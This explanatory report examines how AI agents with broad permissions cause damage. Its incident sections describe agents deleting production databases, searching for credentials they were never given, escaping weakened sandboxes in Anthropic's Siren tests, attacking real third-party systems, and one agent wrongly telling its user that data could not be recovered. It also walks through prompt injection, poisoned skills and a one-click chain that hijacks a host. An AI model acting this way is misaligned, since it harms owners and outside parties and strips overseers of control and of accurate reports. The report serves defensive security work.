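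These defaults apply only when no other program launches the agent. According to the July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw launched Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode whenever OpenClaw's policy skipped prompts. By November it launched Claude Code in the default mode, but OpenClaw's policy still took precedence. Someone who chose Claude Code because it asks for permission may therefore see no prompts when OpenClaw launches it.

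An administrator can see which policy is in force by running `openclaw approvals get`, which shows the policy requested in the configuration, what the host's own rules allow and the combined result. For Claude Code, an administrator can check its settings files and any script that starts it. A nightly job with `bypassPermissions` in its launch command runs without prompts, even if programmers see them in their own sessions.

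### Old accounts and old permissions

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Creating one for an agent takes time and sometimes another department's approval, so people reuse an account that already works. Suppose a company made an account six years ago for a script that installed new versions of its website. Since then, engineers have added the right to restart services, a key to the customer database and access to the backup server. Nobody has removed anything, because nobody is sure what would break. If someone installs an agent under that account to summarise error reports, the agent gets all the access the account has accumulated.

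The logs are also misleading because the script and the agent appear under one name. An administrator may first notice an old account doing new things, such as running commands at unusual hours or connecting to a machine the script never used. It is better to check earlier by comparing the account's permissions with its activity over the last few months. Cloud providers often record when a key or permission was last used, which makes this comparison much easier than on an ordinary server.

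Agents can also keep access after an administrator tries to remove it. A process that already has a file open can generally continue to use it after an administrator changes the file's mode. Similarly, if an administrator removes an account from the `docker` group, programs already running under that account keep their membership until they restart. An agent that runs for weeks can therefore have access the current settings no longer give it.

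Agent runtimes add their own permissions, and revoking one may not take effect immediately. When OpenClaw runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the owner can choose to always allow a particular tool. OpenClaw reads that permission when it prepares a session, so revoking it does not affect the session in progress. Standing permissions for scheduled commands are stricter. Each covers only one exact command, folder and set of environment variables, and OpenClaw checks it at every use, but by default it never expires. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) argues that excess access remains a risk after the first authorisation because attackers can later reuse it for actions outside the original task.

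On Linux, the file `/proc/<process number>/status` lists the groups and capabilities that a running process has. If they differ from the account's current settings, the agent needs a restart. In OpenClaw, `openclaw approvals grants list` shows the standing permissions for scheduled jobs and how often each has been used.

### What sub-agents and extensions inherit

Many agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each part of the work. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, each sub-agent starts with the tool rules of its parent or of the agent the parent calls on, then loses a fixed set of tools, including those for scheduling jobs and reading the Gateway's configuration. A parent also can't normally get around its own restrictions by handing work to a less restricted agent, unless the owner has specifically allowed it.

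These rules apply to OpenClaw's tools, not to the account. A sub-agent without the scheduling tool can usually still schedule a job through the operating system if it has the shell. OpenClaw's audit checks for a related mistake, where the owner has forbidden the tools that change files but left an unsandboxed shell available. Sub-agents also inherit the parent's sandbox setting by default, so an unsandboxed parent normally starts unsandboxed children. By default, sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, down to a depth of five.

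Plugins, which extend the Gateway, get more access because they run inside its process. OpenClaw tells owners to treat them as trusted code. Even a plugin that only shows the weather can read the stored credentials and run commands under the owner's account. Skills, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of task, need similar caution because the agent may follow them with all its permissions.

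An administrator can find excess access by listing the installed plugins and skills, with a reason for each. Checking accounts won't reveal it, because everything runs under the same one. OpenClaw's audit also warns when plugins load without an explicit list of approved ones.

### What the source-code audit found

In their June 2026 audit, Zhang, Li and their colleagues describe OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw as local agents in which every part of the runtime has the same privileges on the host. A fault in the part that loads skills can therefore do as much damage as one in the part that runs commands. But the audit's data on flaws come only from OpenClaw.

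Zhang and colleagues started with the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They left out 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and 26 because the affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. Of the remaining 446 flaws, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The largest class was authorisation bypass, where someone gets past a check on what they may do, with 77 flaws. The next largest were 31 flaws that let a request reach files outside the intended folder and 30 that let an attacker insert commands.

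The researchers then tested whether automatic scanners could have found these flaws by reading the code without running it. They wrote new rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 flaws published before April, and tested them on the 217 that came later. With the scanners' standard rules, Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL 13.8%. With the new rules, Semgrep flagged 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%.

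That test was generous because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that developers later repaired. When the researchers ran the scanners on OpenClaw's live code and checked 50 warnings by hand, only 6 identified real flaws. The audit is good evidence that standard scanners miss most flaws in this agent, but much weaker evidence of how many remain.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system they affected. About half concerned the Gateway's network interface or the channels that bring in messages, and only three concerned the interface with the host operating system. OpenClaw's developers intend the agent to run commands with all the owner's permissions, so this access does not count as a flaw, and the low number does not show that it was safe. Advisory totals also rise when more researchers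 look for flaws, and the first 73 came from one coordinated audit.

### How many agents are exposed or have too much access?

Most published counts measure something else, namely how many OpenClaw Gateways strangers can reach over the internet. *Security Overview* collects the counts from February 2026, and *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, gives a later one:

| Reported count | Date | Method |
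|---|---|---|
| 40,214 | 2 February | The security-rating firm SecurityScorecard searched for the small icon that OpenClaw's web page shows in a browser tab. |
| 42,665 | 9 February | Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, listed this many. |
| More than 135,000 | 9 February | Follow-up scans, again using the icon. |
| About 500,000 or more | Late March | Live checks of internet-facing installations. |

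The two counts from 9 February differ by a factor of three, so the result depends heavily on the method. A matching icon shows that a web page answers at an address, but not that a stranger can log in, and a rented server that changes address may count twice. *ASTELD* estimates that an attacker could use known flaws to take over more than 15,000 of the 500,000 in late March, or about 3%.

The exposure is plausible, given how people install the program. *ASTELD* attributes it to Docker misconfiguration, cloud hosting and users' choices. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts only local connections, but OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default. The developers advise owners to protect them with a login. Someone who chooses a container for safety may therefore put the Gateway on the internet unintentionally.

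None of these scans can show whether an agent has too much access, because the account it runs under isn't visible from outside. A laptop behind a home router won't appear in them, even if its agent runs as root. The closest figure comes from the security firm Noma, which found that 53% of its enterprise customers had given OpenClaw privileged access within a weekend, according to *Security Overview*. Noma's customers aren't a representative sample of organisations, and the guide doesn't explain what counted as privileged or how many people in each company were involved. The figure suggests that the problem is common among companies that buy products like Noma's, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is among agents in general.

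*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses behind problems that users reported with OpenClaw, and 35.3% involved access, such as weak logins or agents acting beyond their intended permissions. This figure covers only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave. In one case, a user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

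### The case for broad access

Narrow permissions can cause failures by stopping an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent updating a web server removes the old version, then finds that it lacks permission to write to the folder where the new one belongs. If nobody is awake to approve the change, the website stays down until morning, an outage that broader access would have prevented.

Approval also becomes less useful when an agent asks constantly. Anthropic lists approval fatigue among the problems with asking about every command. Someone who has just approved sixty harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one closely, even if it could delete a database. People probably pay more attention to a prompt that appears twice a day, but the agent then has to do everything else without asking.

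OpenClaw's developers also have a reasonable argument for their default. The owner of a personal computer can already run any of these commands, and skipping prompts is useful for trusted automation or on a machine already inside another sandbox. Broad access risks little on a disposable machine with no private data and no keys to other systems. The argument is weaker on a computer full of mail and saved logins, because the developers warn that any web page, email or document the agent reads may contain instructions that didn't come from the owner.

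Open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the necessary files in advance, can justify broad read access and sometimes temporary write access. They don't justify permanent root access or most of the excess access in the examples above. The agent that summarises error reports would work just as well without the key to the customer database.

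## What turns broad access into damage?

An agent with root access does damage only when it runs a harmful command, which it may do for different reasons. It may misjudge its situation, follow text planted by an outsider, or exceed a limit it could have recognised because the limit keeps it from finishing its task. The kernel treats all these commands alike, but the reason matters for prevention, because a better model may make fewer misjudgements and still be steered by a persistent attacker.

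### Mistakes

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which sells tools for writing and hosting software. NDTV described the project as a 12-day experiment. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live production database, which held a list of executive contacts, according to a press report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a temporary order to change nothing.

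Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible". An agent that is still building an app needs a database for testing, but that can be a copy, so access to the production database was an excess permission. If the agent's password had worked only on a copy, the production database would have rejected the same command. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases that weekend.

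Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that this was impossible and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Accounts differ slightly on who recovered it. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did so manually, while the report quoted in the Spanish post credits Replit. Lemkin himself wrote only that the rollback did work. An agent's description of the damage is also model output, and it can be as wrong as the command that caused the damage. Someone who believes the description may start rebuilding on top of data that is still recoverable.

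Masad also promised a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting their code at risk. This is a code freeze that the software enforces, whereas Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the model's input that left the agent's write access unchanged.

The second case came nine months later and involved a newer model. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single request to Railway, which hosted them. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane identified the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, which he called Anthropic's flagship.

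The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token, used it to contact Railway, and deleted a volume (a virtual disk). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reported that the company had not realised the token allowed this. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's tokens had broad permissions across environments, so one found during staging work also gave access to production. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting a volume, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

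Early reports described a lasting loss, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but The Verge noted that the data was eventually recovered. The Verge also advised readers to treat the details with caution, because some came from the chatbot's own explanation of what it had done. That caution is sensible when judging the agent's motives, but the deletion itself is not in doubt.

Restricting the token to staging would have confined the damage there, and removing its right to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion. Backups under a separate credential would have let PocketOS restore the data with little disruption. Crane put more weight on these arrangements than on the model's decision, which seems right, since PocketOS and Railway could have changed any of them beforehand. But the agent also went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, which makes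 this more than a simple mistake and close to the oversteps discussed later.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a third mistake, also from 2026. A researcher at Anthropic asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model took down all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, and expensive computing work was lost. The excess permission was the power to stop other people's jobs. Linux denies ordinary accounts this power over other users' processes, and a shared system for running evaluations can have the same rule if someone builds it in.

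None of these accounts mentions root access. The agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage through credentials for a database and a hosting service, so an administrator who checked only whether they were running as root would have found nothing wrong.

### Outsiders who steer the agent

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the web page as one sequence of text. The runtime marks where each part begins, and developers train models to give less authority to the parts that come from outside. That training can fail, so it is a less reliable safeguard than the kernel's permission check, which compares two numbers.

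Suppose the agent from the previous section, which summarises error reports for a company, runs under the old account with a key to the customer database. A visitor to the company's website types a paragraph into a form, the form fails, and the paragraph ends up in an error report. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, the visitor can have the agent use the database key, even without an account on the company's network. Under an account that could only read error reports and write one summary file, the same paragraph could at worst produce a false summary.

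#### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. In his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy described an example from his time at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the system folder that held them. The company's billing records were in the same folder.

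One customer told a compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy's compiler is the deputy. It acted for both Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was to combine a file's name with permission to use it. A customer would then hand over something like a key instead of a name, and a customer without a key to the billing file could not direct another program to write there.

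An agent with its owner's permissions is a deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of others. It can be misused because the kernel gives it the same access whether its owner or a web page chose the file. Sudo is also a deputy, but it is reasonably safe because it first checks whether a policy allows the account that started it to run the command.

An agent runtime cannot easily copy this. It receives the model's request to run a command, but has no record of which sentence in the model's input led to the request, and often several did. Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply because the owner's request seldom lists the permissions the agent should use. His point that text from a stranger should carry no authority still applies. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends a crude version of this for OpenClaw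 by restricting which tools an agent may use on untrusted data.

#### Malicious extensions

An attacker can also put the instructions into something the owner installs. In January 2026, as a demonstration, security researchers published a poisoned skill for OpenClaw on ClawdHub, a registry where developers share these extensions. MITRE reports that the skill contained a hidden prompt that let the researchers run code of their choice on the user's system once the agent acted on it. An attacker could then have stolen the user's credentials.

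The malicious skill did not have to break through any protection because, according to MITRE, third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write to its long-term memory. The fault therefore lies in the access that every skill gets by default. A skill for formatting reports needs only a folder of reports. In a sandbox with only that folder, no credentials and no network connection, the hidden prompt could have damaged the reports but could not have sent any data out.

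The skill recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look more trustworthy than it was, so the count is weak evidence of how many people installed it and suggests that download counts are a poor reason to trust an extension.

#### From one click to control of the host

The poisoned skill was one of four OpenClaw cases in MITRE's investigation, which it published on 9 February 2026. The most serious involved CVE-2026-25253. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public list of software flaws.) If an OpenClaw user clicked a link to a malicious web page, the attacker could end up running shell commands directly on the user's machine, within milliseconds. MITRE describes it as a chain of several server settings, and each of them was there to prevent this outcome:

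| Setting | What it was for | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who may connect to the Gateway | Keeping strangers away from the agent's controls | The Gateway accepted a connection that the malicious page made through the user's own browser. |
| Whether a person confirms commands | Giving the user a chance to refuse | Whoever controlled the Gateway could switch confirmation off. |
| Where commands run | Keeping commands inside the sandbox | Whoever controlled the Gateway could move them to the host. |

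Two of the three layers of protection, the sandbox and the prompts, depended entirely on the login, because a connection that got past it could also rewrite the configuration where their settings were stored. An owner who had turned on both was still exposed, even though that installation was much stricter than OpenClaw's current defaults.

The attacker then had the same access as the Gateway's account, including root if that account could use sudo without a password. If the settings for the sandbox and approval prompts had been in a file that the Gateway could read but not change, with both the file and its folder owned by another account, the click would probably have given the attacker an agent that was still in its sandbox and still asking for approval. The owner would have the inconvenience of logging in to the other account to change a setting.

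The two remaining cases show the same lack of separation. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The configuration files behind them contained credentials for the owners' other applications, and the researcher obtained root access inside one agent's container by chatting with the agent. The connected services would have been safer if the credentials had been stored where the agent's process could not read them.

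In the other, the security firm HiddenLayer built a web page with text that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to structure the model's input. The model responded by calling a tool that ran commands without restriction. The commands planted instructions that became part of the agent's input in later sessions, and an attacker could use them to keep sending new orders. The attack required permission to run shell commands and to alter the agent's own standing instructions, both of which a session for reading web pages rarely needs. Without permission to alter those instructions, closing the session would probably have ended the attack.

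MITRE found a related weakness in OpenClaw's memory, which stored notes from web pages, the owner's commands and skill output in the same way, with no record of how much to trust each and no expiry date. A sentence the agent read on a website in March could therefore influence a command in May.

All four cases came from researchers, and MITRE does not report that anyone lost data in them. It rates most of the techniques as "demonstrated". Compromised extensions and data theft through an agent's tools get the higher rating, "realized", which means that attackers have used them outside a laboratory, though not necessarily against OpenClaw. The cases are good evidence that the attacks work, but they provide little information about how often they happen.

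MITRE also writes that systems like OpenClaw introduce "entirely new exploit execution paths" that traditional security models do not cover. The paths are new, but Hardy had already described a program that uses its own permissions on a stranger's behalf. His diagnosis fits all four cases well enough that an administrator who had taken it seriously would have distrusted the design before anyone published an attack.

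### Agents that go past their limits to finish a task

The third cause is the agent bypassing an obstacle to its task. No outsider is involved, and the agent may fully understand its situation. For example, an agent that cannot install a package might find an administrator's password in a forgotten file and use it solely to install the package.

Anthropic measured this tendency in tests published in November 2026. In one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with credentials or files outside it that would help with the task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used such material in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5's rate was roughly 12 times that of either other model. The difference between the other two is about four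 scenarios, which is too small to rank them.

A second test, Siren, separates behaviours that the first figure combines. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Siren gives models routine tasks in intentionally weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. It has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, which are the same for every model. The instructions never tell or permit the model to leave the sandbox, but many add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that a second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one, so nothing the model does affects real systems.

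In Siren, Anthropic scored whether a model reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Anthropic calls this last behavior misaligned use.

| Model | Used outside material (first test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | No figure | 12.7% |
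| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The newer models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, so most of the improvement is in what they do after finding a way out. This should only partly reassure an administrator, because when an agent reads a file of passwords and decides not to use them, the passwords are still in its input and may also be in the runtime's records.

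The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often the models reached outside. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Faisal reports that removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. People who set up agents often write instructions like these. An owner who tells an agent that it has full control of the server may mean only that it need not ask about small things, but the model can treat this as permission to open whatever it can reach.

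Naming the sandbox and listing six plain rules made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. One rule was to stop and say so if the model needed something it had not received. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also lowered the rate of reaching outside, by 7 to 33 points. With these two measures and an automatic check on commands, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

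Anthropic deliberately broke every sandbox in the test, so the results cannot support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". A sandbox without the hole would have stopped every model in every scenario, whatever instructions the models had. According to 杨, Anthropic itself warned that the measures do not replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

#### What the test can show about deployed agents

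Such a test is good for comparing models, since the access stays the same and only the model changes. It can also help identify which instructions make a model more careful. As Anthropic has said, it doesn't measure how often deployed agents leave their sandboxes. Every scenario included both a way out of the sandbox and an incentive to use it, and real sandboxes may lack one or both.

Let *q* be the share of test scenarios in which a model uses outside material, and *p* the share of real tasks in which the agent has a similar hole and lure. If the agent behaves as it did in the test, it will overstep in a share *p* × *q* of real tasks. If *p* is one in a thousand, Mythos 5.2 would overstep in about 31 of every million tasks and Mythos 5 in about 390. The test measures *q*, but *p* depends on how each organisation has set up its machines. On a server where the agent runs without a sandbox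 under an account full of old keys, *p* could be close to one.

Deployed agents may also behave differently from the tested ones. The models in Siren ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. Most people never use Mythos 5.2 itself, and the widely available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These differences would tend to make the test's rates too high for deployed agents.

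Another difference might make the figures too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In separate automated audits, Anthropic's reviewers examined Mythos 5.2's internals as well as its output, and judged that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair. If a model is careful because it suspects a test, its 3.1% figure doesn't tell us how it would behave on a server with no sign of one. But the audits were separate from the sandbox tests, so they don't show that the low figures are wrong.

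#### Oversteps on real systems

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was the excess permission, and connecting the model only to the simulated network would have kept all nine runs inside the exercise. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

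Four other incidents look similar but are harder to classify. In exercises built by an outside company, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a real company because it believes those instructions is making a mistake, but continuing after noticing signs that the company is real is worse. The company would see the same attack in either case. Anthropic notified those affected. The exercises didn't require internet access, so blocking it at the network would have prevented all four incidents.

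Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search covered many sessions in which the model presumably could not reach the internet, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

Fewer figures are available from ordinary use. In material on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain oversteps in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and said they served the user's task rather than any aim of the model's own. An agent may produce hundreds of completions, or single outputs, during one job, so the share of jobs affected could be considerably higher. The figure also excludes any oversteps that monitoring missed. Still, it is far below the 12.7% that the same model scored in Siren, as one would expect if most real tasks offer no weakness to exploit and no incentive to exploit one.

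### How far better models would help

Better models should make fewer of the simplest mistakes, such as confusing a live database with a test copy. The PocketOS case is a reason not to expect too much from this, because Crane was using what he considered the best model Anthropic then sold, in a well-known coding tool.

The third cause is less predictable. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% in Mythos 5 to under 2% in Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic also warns that more capable models are "better at finding unexpected paths to a goal", often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Ability and restraint can improve independently, and the drop in misaligned use probably came more from training on boundaries than from greater ability. According to 杨, Anthropic thinks such training may have contributed but does not fully know why the newer models did better. Organisations therefore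 have no firm reason to expect the same improvement from the next model or from another company's.

Better models are least likely to eliminate damage from prompt injection because attackers, unlike mistakes, adapt to the model. An attacker can keep trying different texts until one works. A model that resists nearly every attempt is therefore much safer against careless attackers than against persistent ones, and it becomes a more attractive target as its owners trust it with more.

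Permissions limit the damage in all of these cases. The developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's example that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model "finding a 'creative' path". Similarly, a token limited to staging would have kept the PocketOS agent out of production, whether it was acting on a mistake or on an idea someone had planted in a web page.

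Permissions do not prevent damage within the limits they set. An agent that corrects customer records must be able to change them, so it can also ruin them by mistake, by following a stranger's instructions, or by going too far to finish the task. Protection against this damage depends on the quality of the model and on having a recent backup.

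## Why is the danger greater on a government network?

A badly configured agent on a home computer can damage that computer and anything its stored keys give access to. On an office network, those keys may give access to hundreds of other machines. Large companies have this problem too, and there is little evidence that governments configure their agents any worse. The danger is greater on a government network mainly because the damage would be more serious, since these networks hold records that citizens were required to provide, and some supply software to classified systems.

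### How one agent endangers a whole network

Suppose an agency's administrators install updates on its 400 office computers through one account that has administrator rights on all of them. One of those computers has an agent that runs as root. The agent reads a document containing planted instructions, or hits an obstacle in its task, and starts looking for credentials.

An agent with root access will probably find any credentials that administrators have left on the machine, such as a key in a maintenance script or a login token still in memory from the last update. The agent can use these to log in to another computer with all the administrators' permissions. It can then search that computer too, and may find a key to the file server or to the central service that manages everyone's accounts.

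Security engineers call this lateral movement. An intruder who steals the credential can do the same without using the agent again.

Shared credentials turn a small risk on each machine into a large one for the network. Suppose each of the 400 computers has a 1% chance of running an agent that exposes the credentials stored there, independently of the others. If every computer has its own administrator password, the agency should expect about four to be compromised. If one credential works everywhere, the same 1% risk creates about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of at least one exposure, which can compromise all 400. In practice the risks aren't independent, because agencies tend to install the same agent with the same settings on many machines.

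Lateral movement is hard to notice because every login is valid. The log on the next computer shows the administrators' account logging in, as it does most weeks. Defenders have to look for unusual patterns, such as one account connecting to 60 machines in ten minutes. Such patterns become a weaker sign once administrators use agents for routine maintenance, since a legitimate agent may do the same.

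In July 2026, an OpenAI agent moved through the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without a human attacker directing it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, the agent used a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then took over another company's code sandbox as a base. From there it broke into Hugging Face through two flaws in its dataset-processing systems, obtained credentials, ran commands and spent days moving through the network looking for answers to its test.

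The agent also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). It didn't need a new software flaw to get into those accounts.

### What is typical of government networks

Many government systems are old. Leslie Nielsen, head of security at the email security company Mimecast, told Nextgov/FCW that some federal infrastructure is so big and so old that it has "little nooks and crannies" for an agent to find. Age also makes least privilege harder to apply. An old records system may have only read-only accounts and accounts with full access, so an administrator who wants an agent to correct addresses has to give it full access.

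Separating networks can reduce some of this danger, because a stolen credential is useless on a machine the agent can't reach. If firewalls divided the agency's 400 computers into ten groups of 40, one exposed credential would normally endanger only 40 machines. But administrators want to manage all ten groups from one desk, and an agent using their credentials can also use any firewall exceptions they make for themselves. The former officials and experts interviewed by Nextgov/FCW called poor separation a federal weakness, but gave no figures for how common it is.

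Governments also rely heavily on contractors. Nielsen pointed out that a contractor may keep its federal and commercial systems apart, but the same employees often use both, so access to one could eventually lead to the other. Contractors can weaken an agency's security even without an AI agent. In *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the FBI's cyber chief blamed a contractor for failing to apply an available fix. The resulting intrusion may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees.

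Unclassified documents can also become sensitive in combination. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, gave an example, repeated in 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026). The location of dangerous materials and the weak points of the building that stores them may each be unclassified, but anyone who has both knows where and how to break in. FPIF's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a commentary, notes that Pentagon doctrine warns about combining data in this way.

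Agents make it much more likely that unclassified documents will be combined into something that should be classified. An employee who needs one document usually opens one, whereas an agent asked to find everything relevant may read 300 and write a summary. File permissions can't prevent this, because the kernel checks each file separately and has no rule that lets a process read either of two documents but not both. The summary might need to be classified even though the agent was allowed to read every source, and it would be stored on an unclassified disk.

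Finally, some government services can't stop. The safe response to an intruder with root access is to rebuild the machine, but an agency that dispatches ambulances or pays benefits can't switch everything off for a week. It may have to keep using machines it no longer trusts while it replaces them a few at a time. Private organizations can face the same problem. Pentagon official Emil Michael included rural hospitals and wastewater plants, which he described as part of the private sector, among the systems that need repair before adversaries can find their flaws with AI (Defense One, 2026).

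### The agent on NIPRNet

On 29 October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a sensitive Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (Constantin, 2026, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*). The report relied on unnamed sources, who placed the incident earlier in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account*).

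Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds controlled unclassified information, material that isn't secret but needs a review before release. The system runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. Staff and contractors use it for email and web browsing, so it connects to the internet, though behind heavy security.

According to WIRED's sources, the contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. It saved code into the system on the contractor's behalf and ran for two months before anyone discovered it.

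The agent also needed the internet for its work, and while online it appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. WIRED did not name the site, but reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had flagged it as high risk. A flaw in the site could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials.

The access the sources describe sounds more like administrator rights in a cloud system than literal root on one machine. The difference would not have limited the agent much, because anyone who can start a cloud server can usually get root on it.

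Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. It is unclear whether the company denies that anyone connected the agent, or only that doing so broke any rule. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems.

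| Subject | What WIRED's sources allege | What is disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A contractor gave a personal agent their credentials, and it ran for two months with administrative access. | Accenture rejects the allegations. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied them. |
| Data leaving the network | The agent appears to have sent out credentials, passwords and a network map. | Nobody has established publicly whether the outside site kept them or whether anyone used them. |
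| Reporting | Accenture's staff did not treat the matter as urgent, and the company did not at first report it to the government. | Accenture says it met its obligations. |
| Classified systems | One source called the incident "100 percent a national security threat". | WIRED reported no evidence that hackers had entered any classified system. |

It is also unclear why the agent would have sent the credentials. It might have followed instructions planted on the site, or it might have included the credentials in a request to a tool it was using. The Pentagon would have to replace the passwords either way, but only planted instructions would mean that an attacker was already involved.

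Experts described how such a leak could expose more sensitive networks. Programmers test some tools on NIPRNet before others install them on isolated networks that handle secret or top secret information. An attacker with the leaked credentials could add a backdoor, or secret way in, to the code being tested. Isolation would not keep the backdoor out if staff then installed the code on those networks themselves.

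According to 凤凰网, Williams said that the government's automatic checks look for accidental flaws and may not recognise a deliberate backdoor. He added that AI writes code much faster than people do, which puts more pressure on reviewers. Someone could plausibly insert a backdoor this way, but WIRED did not report that anyone had.

The founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, said that the government wants projects faster and cheaper, and that contractors that admit to a security incident may lose their contracts. Contractors therefore have reasons to use agents and to keep quiet when something goes wrong. They can also have a lot of money at stake. Accenture has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million from the Defense Department, though this is not evidence that it concealed anything.

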